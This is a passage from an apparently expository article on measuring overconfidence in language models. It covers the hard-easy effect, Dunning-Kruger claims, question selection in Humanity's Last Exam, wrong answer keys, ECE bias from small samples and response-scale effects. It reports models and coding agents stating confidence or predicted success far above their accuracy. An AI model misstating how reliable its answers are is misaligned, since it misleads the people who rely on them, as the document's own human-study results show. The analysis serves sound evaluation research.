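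Juslin and colleagues found that, in 17 samples from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced this drop to 4.1 points, and correcting only for the shared luck reduced it to 4.2. With both corrections, the drop was 2.0 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. But the uncertainty was large enough to allow a drop of nearly 5 points, and they warned that errors in the two corrections could add up.

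They also proposed a stricter standard for claiming that people's thinking is biased. Noise is expected to produce overconfidence when accuracy on two-choice questions is below about 75%, so convincing evidence of bias has to include overconfidence when accuracy is higher than that. They found no such overconfidence in studies that drew their questions at random from a defined subject area.

Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to regression use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some force, because a wrong confidence estimate misleads the people who rely on it whatever its cause. Juslin and colleagues also accept that excess confidence is more than a measurement error if the same subjects keep showing it on repeated tests. They doubt only that explaining it requires a special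 tendency to overrate one's knowledge.

### Life expectancy as a test of confidence

Michael and colleagues, who found 88% mean confidence and 79% accuracy across 11 models, also found a hard-easy effect. They had preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis in advance, but they examined the effect of difficulty across the question sets afterwards. Averaging their published figures over the 11 models gives the following results for four of the sets.

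| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Reading questions from a college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

The models were slightly more confident about the logic problems than about the reading questions, although they got far more of the logic problems wrong. Difficulty also varied between models. On the same logic problems, GPT-4o looked very overconfident, with 36% correct and 86% confidence, while o3 looked underconfident, with 97% correct and 82% confidence.

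Noise doesn't easily explain the trivia result. Ten of the 11 models were overconfident on the true-or-false questions, and nine of those ten got more than 75% right, so they meet the standard that Juslin and colleagues set. Errors in the answer key could still explain part of the measured overconfidence.

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a set of questions about the age at which an American man or woman will die, given their current age. The model gives an age and the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess of 78 with a five-year margin is correct if the person dies between 73 and 83.

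The true probability that the guess is right can be calculated from official life tables. The chance that a man who has reached 25 will die at 80 is the chance that he survives every year from 25 to 79, multiplied by the chance that an 80-year-old man dies within the year. Adding these chances for every age from 73 to 83 gives the probability for the whole range. The guess is scored by this probability rather than by when one person actually died, so an unlikely death can't make an easy question look hard.

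The models' stated confidence rose with the margin, but much less than the true probability did. At the narrowest margin, they stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%, and at the widest, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

Merkle's argument is weaker here than for ordinary tests. The question includes the margin, and luck doesn't affect the scores, so a respondent that used this information properly would show almost no tilt. DeepSeek-R1 came close to that. Claude Haiku 3 was at the other extreme, with confidence that averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty.

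### Can noise explain the average error?

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 100% minus the success rate of the best possible guess. The tilt in the next table is how many points overconfidence grows for each extra point of difficulty. A tilt of 0 means confidence falls as much as it should as questions get harder, and a tilt of 1 means it doesn't fall at all.

| Models in LifeEval | Mean confidence | Mean score | Average error | Tilt |
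|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | −0.7 points | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | +13.7 points | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 points | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 points | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chat) | 63.6% | 53.8% | +9.8 points | 0.19 |

The best possible guesses would have scored 56.8% on average, so both groups were good at guessing ages. They differed in how well they judged those guesses. The tilt and the average error can also vary separately, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a larger average error than GPT-4o but much less tilt.

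Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise in the models' confidence. In support of this, stated confidence had an average correlation with the true probability of 0.94 in the reasoning models but 0.48 in the chat models. But they don't think noise and hard questions explain all of the overconfidence in their study, because a model may also fail to account for relevant facts it lacks.

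Ordinary noise can't produce the chat models' average error of 13.7 points. Errors equally likely in both directions leave the average unchanged. Errors at the ends of the scale pull the average toward the middle, but the chat models' mean score was already close to 50%. A model that picked numbers between 0% and 100% at random would average 50% and look slightly underconfident.

The numbers fit better if the chat models lean on a habitual figure that is well above 50%. Giving the true probability a weight of 0.27 and a fixed figure of 71.5% a weight of 0.73 reproduces their mean confidence:

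0.27 × 52.8 + 0.73 × 71.5 ≈ 66.5.

A habitual confidence of about 70% might be sensible for a model that knew nothing about the questions, since models get at least that many right on many tests. It isn't sensible when the model is told in the question that its guess must be within one year of the correct answer. Noise can explain some of the weight a model gives to its habitual figure, but not why that figure is so high.

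Michael and colleagues set every model except o3 to give its most probable answer each time. Most of the "noise" was therefore a stable failure to match confidence to the question, not random variation between runs, and repeating the same question and averaging the answers would not have removed it.

Both groups faced the same questions and had nearly the same scores, so difficulty can't explain why the chat models were 13 points more confident. Reasoning may not explain it either, because the groups also differ in size and age. Some reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But it found them in only one response from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model with an average error of −1.4 points and a tilt of 0.18.

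*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning within the same models, which is a better test of its effect. The study asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate statistics such as the prevalence of a disease and to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. More reasoning effort made no consistent difference. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. If the models' errors followed a bell curve centred on the truth, even a rate of 44% would mean the ranges were less than a third as wide as they should have been. Random variation in their width would be unlikely to cause an error that large.

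### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The hard-easy effect concerns questions of different difficulty, but a similar pattern appears among people of different ability. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with low scores on a test greatly overestimated how they had done compared with others, while people with high scores slightly underestimated it. They attributed this to people who lack a skill also lacking what they need to notice their mistakes. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* gives the example of grammar, where writing a correct sentence and recognising one require the same knowledge.

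Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, proposed a simpler explanation that combines regression with a general tendency to rate oneself above average. Suppose everyone estimates their percentile (the share of people they outscored) with the same formula:

estimate = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50).

| Quarter of the group | Actual percentile | Estimate | Error | Error if 50 replaces 65 |
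|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 | +30 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 | +10 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 | −10 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 | −30 |

The lowest quarter makes by far the largest error even though everyone has equally poor insight. If estimates started from 50 instead of 65, the errors would be symmetrical. If everyone had accurate insight but kept the 15 extra points, every group's error would be +15. In Krueger and Mueller's data, the asymmetry also disappeared when they removed either component. They also repeated the original kind of study and found no evidence that differences in insight were responsible.

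Kruger and Dunning replied that correcting for unreliable test scores did not remove the pattern from their own data. Most later studies that make such corrections still find that low scorers are overconfident, though by less than the raw comparison suggests. The remaining dispute is about the cause. Under the regression account, the pattern can appear even if unskilled people don't have *less* insight than others. This doesn't imply that people judge themselves well, since the account's formula gives everyone poor insight.

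In LifeEval, reasoning and chat models were almost equally skilled at guessing ages, but the reasoning models' confidence followed the true probabilities much more closely. A model's score alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges its own answers.

### Claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect in models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports that weaker models overestimated their performance more, and that the models were most overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog.

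The main comparison has the problem that Merkle described, because the paper compares overconfidence with the same accuracy figures used to calculate it. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy but varied as much between languages as accuracy did, the correlation between overconfidence and accuracy would still be about −0.71. If confidence were the same for every language, it would be −1. The graphs therefore show that confidence changed less than accuracy did, but they can't show that a lack of skill caused the overconfidence.

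The study's second measure of confidence is harder to interpret. The models chose which of two questions they were more confident about. The researchers turned these choices into scores with a rating system like the one for chess players, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Those scores rank the questions but contain no information about how many the model expects to get right. A model that was certain of every answer would still have to choose one question from each pair, so its average score could easily be near 0.5, and it would look underconfident if it got 90% right.

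The tables don't support the conclusion either. Overestimation there is the first measure of confidence minus the second, so it doesn't involve accuracy. It correlates positively with performance (0.775), and the paper itself concludes that overestimation is higher where performance is better, which is the reverse of a Dunning-Kruger effect. The correlations and p-values for languages are also identical to those for models, probably because one set was copied from the other. The p-value of about 0.00000002 is possible with 37 languages but not with six models, where even a perfect match in rank would give about 0.003.

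The paper does not rule out a purely statistical explanation for the effect. Its data may well contain real overconfidence about rare languages, but showing this would require a different analysis.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) present stronger evidence in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and asked five models for an answer and a confidence level on each. The last column of the table shows how many points accuracy fell on average when stated confidence fell by 10 points.

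| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Fall in accuracy per 10 points of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points | 25.7 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points | 27.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points | 14.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points | 6.7 points |

In four of the five models, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the bias grew as the models became less sure. According to the fitted line, GPT-4o got 80% right when it stated 100%, but only about 54% when it stated 90%, so the gap grew from 20 points to about 36. In a group of people who answered some of the same questions, accuracy fell by only about 5 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, from 81% when they stated 100% to 54% when they stated 50%.

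Noise in stated confidence can explain the human slope but not the slopes of those four models. Such noise makes accuracy change *less* than confidence. In the example with 1,000 questions, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when stated confidence fell from 90% to 60%, or 6 points for every 10. If the models' confidence contained such noise, their slopes would be even steeper without it.

Sun and colleagues describe the steep slopes as a Dunning-Kruger effect and suggest that models can't detect what is missing from their training data. Hobor and colleagues call the same result an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern. Neither label fits well, because the slopes compare different questions answered by one model, whereas Kruger and Dunning compared people with different scores. A simpler explanation is that the models' stated confidence varies too little. If GPT-4o's chance of being right varies between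 54% and 80% but its stated confidence stays between 90% and 100%, that confidence contains useful information about difficulty, but on a badly compressed scale.

The average overconfidence is also too large to be explained by noise alone. On yes-or-no questions, confidence should not be below 50%, and random numbers between 50% and 100% average 75%. A respondent with 63% accuracy and completely random confidence would therefore be overconfident by about 12 points, but GPT-4o was overconfident by 30 points. The difficulty of the questions doesn't make such a large error unavoidable either, since the human participants got 66% right and were overconfident by only 4 points.

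GPT-3.5 is a special case because it got 35% of these questions right, while random guessing would have got about half. Missing knowledge alone wouldn't produce a score that low, so another problem, such as a preference for "yes" or "no", probably contributed.

The error affects people who use the answers. In a second experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their overconfidence rose too, by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's confidence.

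### Measuring tilt and average error separately

The best remedy is to use questions with known probabilities, as LifeEval does. Dice, cards and other games of chance would also work. For ordinary questions, researchers can estimate a model's chance of success by having it attempt each question many times in separate conversations, with enough randomness in its output for the answers to vary. This takes more computing, and the estimate applies only to that model.

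When known probabilities aren't available, researchers can use half the data to group questions by difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues took this method from a 1999 study by Joshua Klayman and others. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly in every programming language and always states 80%. By luck, it gets 12 of 20 questions right in one language and 16 of 20 in another. If researchers use the same 20 questions for both steps, the model looks overconfident by 20 points in the seemingly harder language and perfectly calibrated in the seemingly easier one. If they instead use ten questions from each language to decide which is harder and the other ten to measure the gap, the expected gap is 10 points in both, which is the model's real overconfidence.

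Splitting the data removes the effect of shared luck but not the effect of noisy confidence. Researchers can estimate the effect of noisy confidence by simulating an unbiased respondent with a realistic amount of noise. Juslin and colleagues estimated a noise variance of 0.02, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points. Their simulated respondent was 6 points overconfident when accuracy was 50% and 6 points underconfident when it was 100%, so only results beyond those values would need another explanation. For a language model, researchers could estimate the noise from the spread of its answers to different wordings of the same question. Merkle warns that noise estimates fitted to confidence data probably include some systematic bias. A simulation based on them could therefore make real bias look like an effect of noise.

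Finally, studies should report the average error and the tilt as two numbers, along with the average difficulty of the test:

overconfidence = average error + tilt × (difficulty − average difficulty).

For the chat models in LifeEval, the average error is 13.7 points, the tilt is 0.73 and the average difficulty is about 43 points. If the relationship between error and difficulty is linear, the same models would show no average overconfidence on a version of the test with an average difficulty of about 24. Two studies could then correctly report different results for the same chat models, one finding that they are overconfident by 14 points and the other finding no overconfidence on average.

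## Chosen questions, wrong answer keys and small samples

Even a model with no noise in its confidence can look overconfident if researchers pick the questions it gets wrong, mark its right answers as wrong or calculate its score from too few answers. All three problems have affected published results for language models, but they probably don't account for the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy.

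### Trick questions

Someone who doesn't know whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger can use a clue, such as which city has a team in the top football league. If the city with a team is the larger one in 80% of such pairs, 80% is the right confidence for an answer based on that clue. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that people answer quiz questions this way and know fairly well how reliable their clues are. But quiz writers look for surprising questions. If half of the pairs in a quiz are exceptions to the clue, people who rely on it will be 80% confident and 50% correct.

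In their experiment, participants were overconfident by about 14 points on ordinary general-knowledge questions, but their average confidence was within about a point of their accuracy on pairs from a random sample of cities. Juslin (1994) also found overconfidence on questions that people had picked informally, and very little on questions drawn at random from the same subject.

Random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (1992) had people compare randomly chosen pairs of American states and still found it, especially about which state had the higher high-school graduation rate. The clues people trusted probably predicted graduation rates poorly. The city questions were also easier than the general-knowledge ones, so the hard-easy effect could explain part of the difference between them.

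The most extreme form of selection is to keep only the questions a model got wrong. If a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence, it should miss about 30. On a test made of only those missed questions, its confidence is still 70% but its accuracy is 0%, so it looks overconfident by 70 percentage points.

The effect is smaller when confidence varies, because a calibrated model misses more of the questions it was unsure about. If it answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and another 100 with 50%, it misses 10 of the first group and 50 of the second. Its average confidence on the 60 questions it missed is 57%, below its 70% accuracy on all 200. In general, a calibrated model's average confidence on the questions it missed can't exceed its accuracy on all the questions.

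### Humanity's Last Exam

The well-known benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came close to this extreme. It collected very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for shares of a $500,000 prize. Before a question could be submitted, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had to attempt it, along with two more models if it had no image. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, and the final set has 2,500.

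Phan and colleagues then tested eight models, which got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right and had calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. This calibration error resembles the ECE, but it squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. They took the high errors as a sign that models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could answer every question wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time.

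The screening explains why accuracy was so low, but probably doesn't fully explain why confidence was so high. About 19% of attempts produced a question that stumped the panel of models. If the number of attempts roughly matches the number of questions in the pool, no model on the panel can have answered much more than 81% of them correctly. A calibrated model would therefore have averaged at most about 81% confidence on the questions that passed the screening.

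GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7% and calibration error of 89 imply an average confidence of roughly 80% to 92%. Selection could explain even the bottom of that range only if GPT-4o had given nearly the same confidence to every question in the pool and had failed only on questions that all the other models also failed. That seems unlikely, although human reviewers might have happened to favour questions the models were surest about.

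Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were not on the panel, and their calibration errors were still 73 to 87. This is only weak evidence against a selection effect, since another model will usually miss a question that several models have missed.

Later results on *Humanity's Last Exam* show higher accuracy and lower calibration error, but higher accuracy also lowers the largest possible overconfidence. Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam listed a best accuracy of 25.3% in August 2025, with a calibration error of 50. By late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had reached 54.8%, with an error of 39. The last column of the table shows roughly what each model's calibration error would have been if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

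| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, early 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Top model, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Top model, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second model, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third model, November 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

The top model of November 2026 was not much better calibrated than a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error was lower than GPT-4o's mainly because it got more answers right.

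The second and third models had almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. Hard questions and faulty keys should affect two equally accurate models by similar amounts, so most of the 31-point difference probably comes from the models or their settings. Similarly, lower in the table, a model with 20.3% accuracy had an error of 34 and one with 21.6% had an error of 72.

Results from newer versions of the exam won't be directly comparable with earlier ones. In September 2026 the organisers updated HLE-Rolling, which they keep revising, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If the easy questions are those that models now answer correctly, replacing them again selects for questions that models get wrong, which could push calibration errors back up. Another version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial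 Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes its scoring, in which a model checks one answer per question. This measures accuracy but not calibration.

Selection can affect easy tests too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 simple prompts chosen partly for "shock value", meaning that it would be surprising if a leading model failed them. Models are likely to be confident on such questions, including the ones they get wrong. Confidence ratings on this test would therefore probably show more overconfidence than ratings on easy questions drawn at random. The top five models could be overconfident by at most 4 points, however, because they answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

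### Right answers marked wrong

Suppose a model is really right 90% of the time and always states 90%, but a tenth of the answer keys are wrong. On the questions with good keys, it gets its usual 90%. On the rest, graders mark its right answers as wrong, and it scores only if it makes a mistake that happens to match the faulty key. If a quarter of its mistakes do, its measured accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.8125.

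The model is perfectly calibrated, but it looks overconfident by almost 9 points. The same faulty keys would make a calibrated model with 60% true accuracy look overconfident by 5 points, and one with 30% true accuracy by about 1 point. The distortion from wrong keys therefore grows as models become more accurate.

Screening out the questions that a model answers correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 20 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and a model really gets 85% right, it misses 147 of the 980 questions with good keys. On the other 20, it almost never matches the key, whether or not its answer is right. The screening therefore keeps about 167 questions, and the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to about 12%.

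Human review can remove wrong answer keys, but reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After later audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since some reviewers disagreed with a key after missing a decades-old paper that supported it.

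In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score, but others changed the question or the answer key. In one question about a complete oculomotor palsy (a paralysis that affects eye movement), the original key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem.

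They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision. The last two columns cover only the questions where the revision changed the wording or the answer key.

| Model | Accuracy, all | Calibration error, all | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
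| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |

Across the seven models with published figures, the revisions reduced calibration error on the full set by 7 to 10 points, or between an eighth and a fifth of the original error. Some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong keys, so wrong keys could account for a larger share of the error.

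It could also be smaller, because models took part in the checking. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and flagged questions for review when the answers disagreed extremely with the key. Models also proposed repairs after seeing earlier model answers. Experts made the final decisions, but the revised keys may still favour answers that models tend to give, which would make models look more accurate and better calibrated than they are. Having experts write new keys without seeing any model's answer would avoid this.

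The models did show some sensitivity to flawed questions. When Zhai and colleagues repaired the wording of faulty questions, average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Models can't adjust their confidence for mistakes in the answer key, as they can for a condition missing from the question, because they never see the key.

Sometimes a question has more than one defensible answer, but the key accepts only one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, gives an example about metal fatigue. Answering the question requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The key is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

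Older benchmarks have errors too. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which leading models now do very well. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found 63 wrong keys. That is only 1.2% of the questions, but a model that scored 92% would have 432 answers marked wrong, and faulty keys could account for about one in seven of those. The true number of wrong keys may be higher, because comparing models' answers with the key can't reveal a wrong key that the models agree with.

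### Agents that predict their own success

Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as fixing a bug in a program, and their answer key is often a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real software problems, uses such tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. An agent that correctly predicted success on those tasks would have looked overconfident.

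This kind of grading error would have to be very common to explain the largest gaps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour et al., 2026) asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after an attempt. Some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. If the true success rate was 77%, the tests would have had to reject 71% of the correct solutions (0.77 × 0.29 ≈ 0.22). If they rejected 20%, the true success rate would have been 27.5%, leaving a gap of almost 50 points.

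Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) avoid part of the problem in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by tracking models' predictions over the course of a task. All the models they tested were overconfident, although most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Faulty tests can't easily explain this increase, because the same test determines whether the early and late predictions were right.

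Task selection may matter more when the agent chooses its own tasks, as ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, where its forecasts were 51 points too high on average. To see how much of such a gap selection could explain, suppose 100 of 1,000 problems have a 60% chance of being solved and the other 900 have a 10% chance. A model forecasts 60% for 100 problems and 10% for the rest, but only half of the problems it rates at 60% actually have that chance. Its average forecast for all 1,000 is 15%, which is correct. On the 100 it would choose to attempt, it forecasts 60% and solves 35.

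The gap in this example is 25 points. If the model picked its 100 problems at random, it would solve 15 of them and the gap would be 45 points. So selection could produce a gap nearly as large as the one Khaitan and colleagues found, but only if high forecasts contained almost no information about which problems the model could solve. To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to record forecasts for a fixed list of problems and have the model attempt a random sample of them, including some it rated hopeless.

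### Calibration error from chance alone

A perfectly calibrated model will almost never get an ECE of zero. Chance makes accuracy a little too high in some groups and too low in others, and the ECE adds the sizes of these errors, so they don't cancel.

For example, suppose a calibrated model answers 200 questions with confidence close to 80%, and a researcher sorts the answers by confidence into ten groups of 20. The model should get 16 right in each group. Under the binomial distribution, the actual number differs from 16 by 1.4 on average, which is 7 percentage points of accuracy. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.07, although the model has no calibration error. With only 50 questions in ten groups, it would be about 0.13, and with 2,000 it would be about 0.02.

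ConfidenceBench, the 200-question test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, also uses ten groups. It has 50 questions of each of four types: imagining what happens to physical objects, calculating precisely, recalling the exact word at a given place in a book, and stating facts that are practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The lowest ECEs were 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, about what a perfectly calibrated model might get by chance. The highest, 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is far too high to be due to chance.

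Averaging the scores from each model's three runs doesn't remove the upward bias, because every score contains the same bias. Its size also depends on how a model uses the scale. ConfidenceBench's groups have fixed boundaries, such as 20% to 30%, so they can contain very different numbers of answers. A calibrated model that stated 25% on 50 questions and 95% on the other 150 would have an expected ECE of about 0.02. Models that use only a few round numbers therefore have an advantage.

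The simplest correction is a simulation. Researchers keep the model's stated confidences and randomly mark each answer right or wrong, using its stated confidence as the probability that it is right. They then calculate the ECE and repeat the process a few thousand times. The model's actual ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is higher than nearly all of the simulated ones.

Another correction uses the squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each group of *n* answers. Researchers subtract accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (*n* − 1), which estimates how much chance adds to the squared gap. If a model states 80% on 20 questions and gets 14 right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the expected contribution of chance is 0.011, so the apparent 10-point overconfidence could easily be luck.

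Changing the grouping method alone isn't enough. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also calculated a smoothed calibration error that doesn't depend on fixed groups. On the same answers, Claude Opus 4.6's error fell from 0.069 to 0.059, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.086 to 0.115, so the difference between the two models more than tripled.

Small samples don't bias the Brier score upward, so it is a better main score for a test of this size, though it still varies by chance. For a calibrated model that always states 80%, the standard error over 200 questions is about 0.017. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. The one human who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count both models as beating the human, but a difference of 0.002 can't support that.

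The signed gap is still the most direct measure of overconfidence. It isn't biased upward either, but its standard error in the same example is 2.8 points, so a test with 200 questions can't reliably detect overconfidence of less than about 5 or 6 points.

### Missing and hedged replies

Models sometimes refuse to answer, give an unreadable reply or write "I'm not sure" instead of a percentage. Michael and colleagues left out unreadable replies and 54 replies with hedges such as "maybe", because they hadn't decided in advance how to score them. That was a reasonable way to keep to their plan, but a hedge also expresses low confidence. Suppose a model states 90% on 80 questions and gets 56 right, then hedges on 20 and gets 6 right. Its overconfidence is 16 points if the hedges count as 30% and 20 points if they are left out.

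The 54 replies are too few to have changed the averages much in such a large study. A bigger concern is that Michael and colleagues kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which reduced the logic problems from 230 to 86. If difficult problems were more likely to produce broken replies, the remaining ones were easier than the full set, and the 25-point overconfidence on logic problems may be an underestimate. Reporting each model's results on all of its own usable replies would show whether dropping the other questions affected the results.

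ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that leaving out refusals flatters models that refuse hard questions. Their stated rule is to give each refusal a random answer and 25% confidence. Yet their results table counts only the replies that weren't refusals, for example 488 out of 600 for GPT-5 Nano. If its Brier score of 0.133 leaves out the other 112, including them under the stated rule would raise it to about 0.143. GPT-5 Nano would then no longer score better than GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting.

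The rule can favor models that refuse, because a random answer with 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a four-choice question. A model that refused everything would get an expected Brier score of 0.1875, better than five of the 15 models. Most of the refusals on the word-recall questions were about copyright, so the 25% didn't represent doubt about the answer.

The grading prompt in Humanity's Last Exam goes to the other extreme and records 100% confidence when a reply gives none. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in 90 replies and gets 54 right, then gives no readable confidence in ten more and gets three right. Its measured overconfidence is 20 points if researchers drop those ten replies, 18 under ConfidenceBench's stated rule and 25 under the rule in Humanity's Last Exam.

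## Response scales and ways of asking for confidence

Even with fair questions and a correct answer key, measured overconfidence depends on how a model has to express its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model on scenarios that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer and 80% when it gave a number. On the numeric scale, it chose 5, the value for "certain", almost regardless of the scenario.

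### Round numbers and the top of the scale

In LifeEval, the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of five 91.4% of the time and reasoning models 61.1% of the time, although only about a fifth of whole percentages are multiples of five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 18%, was the only model with no apparent preference for them.

Rounding to the nearest five changes a confidence rating by at most 2.5 points, and the errors mostly cancel if the unrounded ratings are spread evenly. Near 100%, the ratings are bunched together, so the errors don't cancel. Suppose two models are each right 98% of the time. One rounds its ratings up to 100% and looks overconfident by 2 points, while the other never gives a rating above 95% and looks underconfident by at least 3.

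Rounding errors are too small to explain some results on easy tests. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 got 98% of the reading questions right but stated 76% confidence on average. The prompt may have contributed, because it required a probability for every option, adding up to 1. A model that gives 4% to each of three wrong options has only 88% left for the one it picks. The true-or-false trivia prompt required only a single number, and the models were overconfident there. But the format can't fully explain the difference, because the logic problems also required a probability for every option and the models were very overconfident on them. Asking for confidence both ways on the same questions would show how much the format matters.

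Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied how confidence ratings cluster at the top of the scale in six models, using questions on academic subjects, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and got 79% of those right. Even if it had rounded up to 100 from values as low as 97.5, it was overconfident by at least 18 points on those questions, so rounding explains little of the gap.

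### Changing the range

Dai and Wang also varied the scale and found that calibration error was lowest on a scale from 0 to 20, falling from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because models default to 17 or 19 less readily than to 90 or 95. The improvement can't come from finer distinctions, because the steps on the 0-to-20 scale correspond to multiples of 5%, which models already prefer on the longer scale.

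Part of the improvement depends on how researchers calculate the ECE. The table compares the ECE for the same answers to academic questions, grouped either by confidence ranges of equal width, such as 80% to 90%, or into groups with equal numbers of answers.

| Model | Scale | ECE, equal widths | ECE, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
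| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

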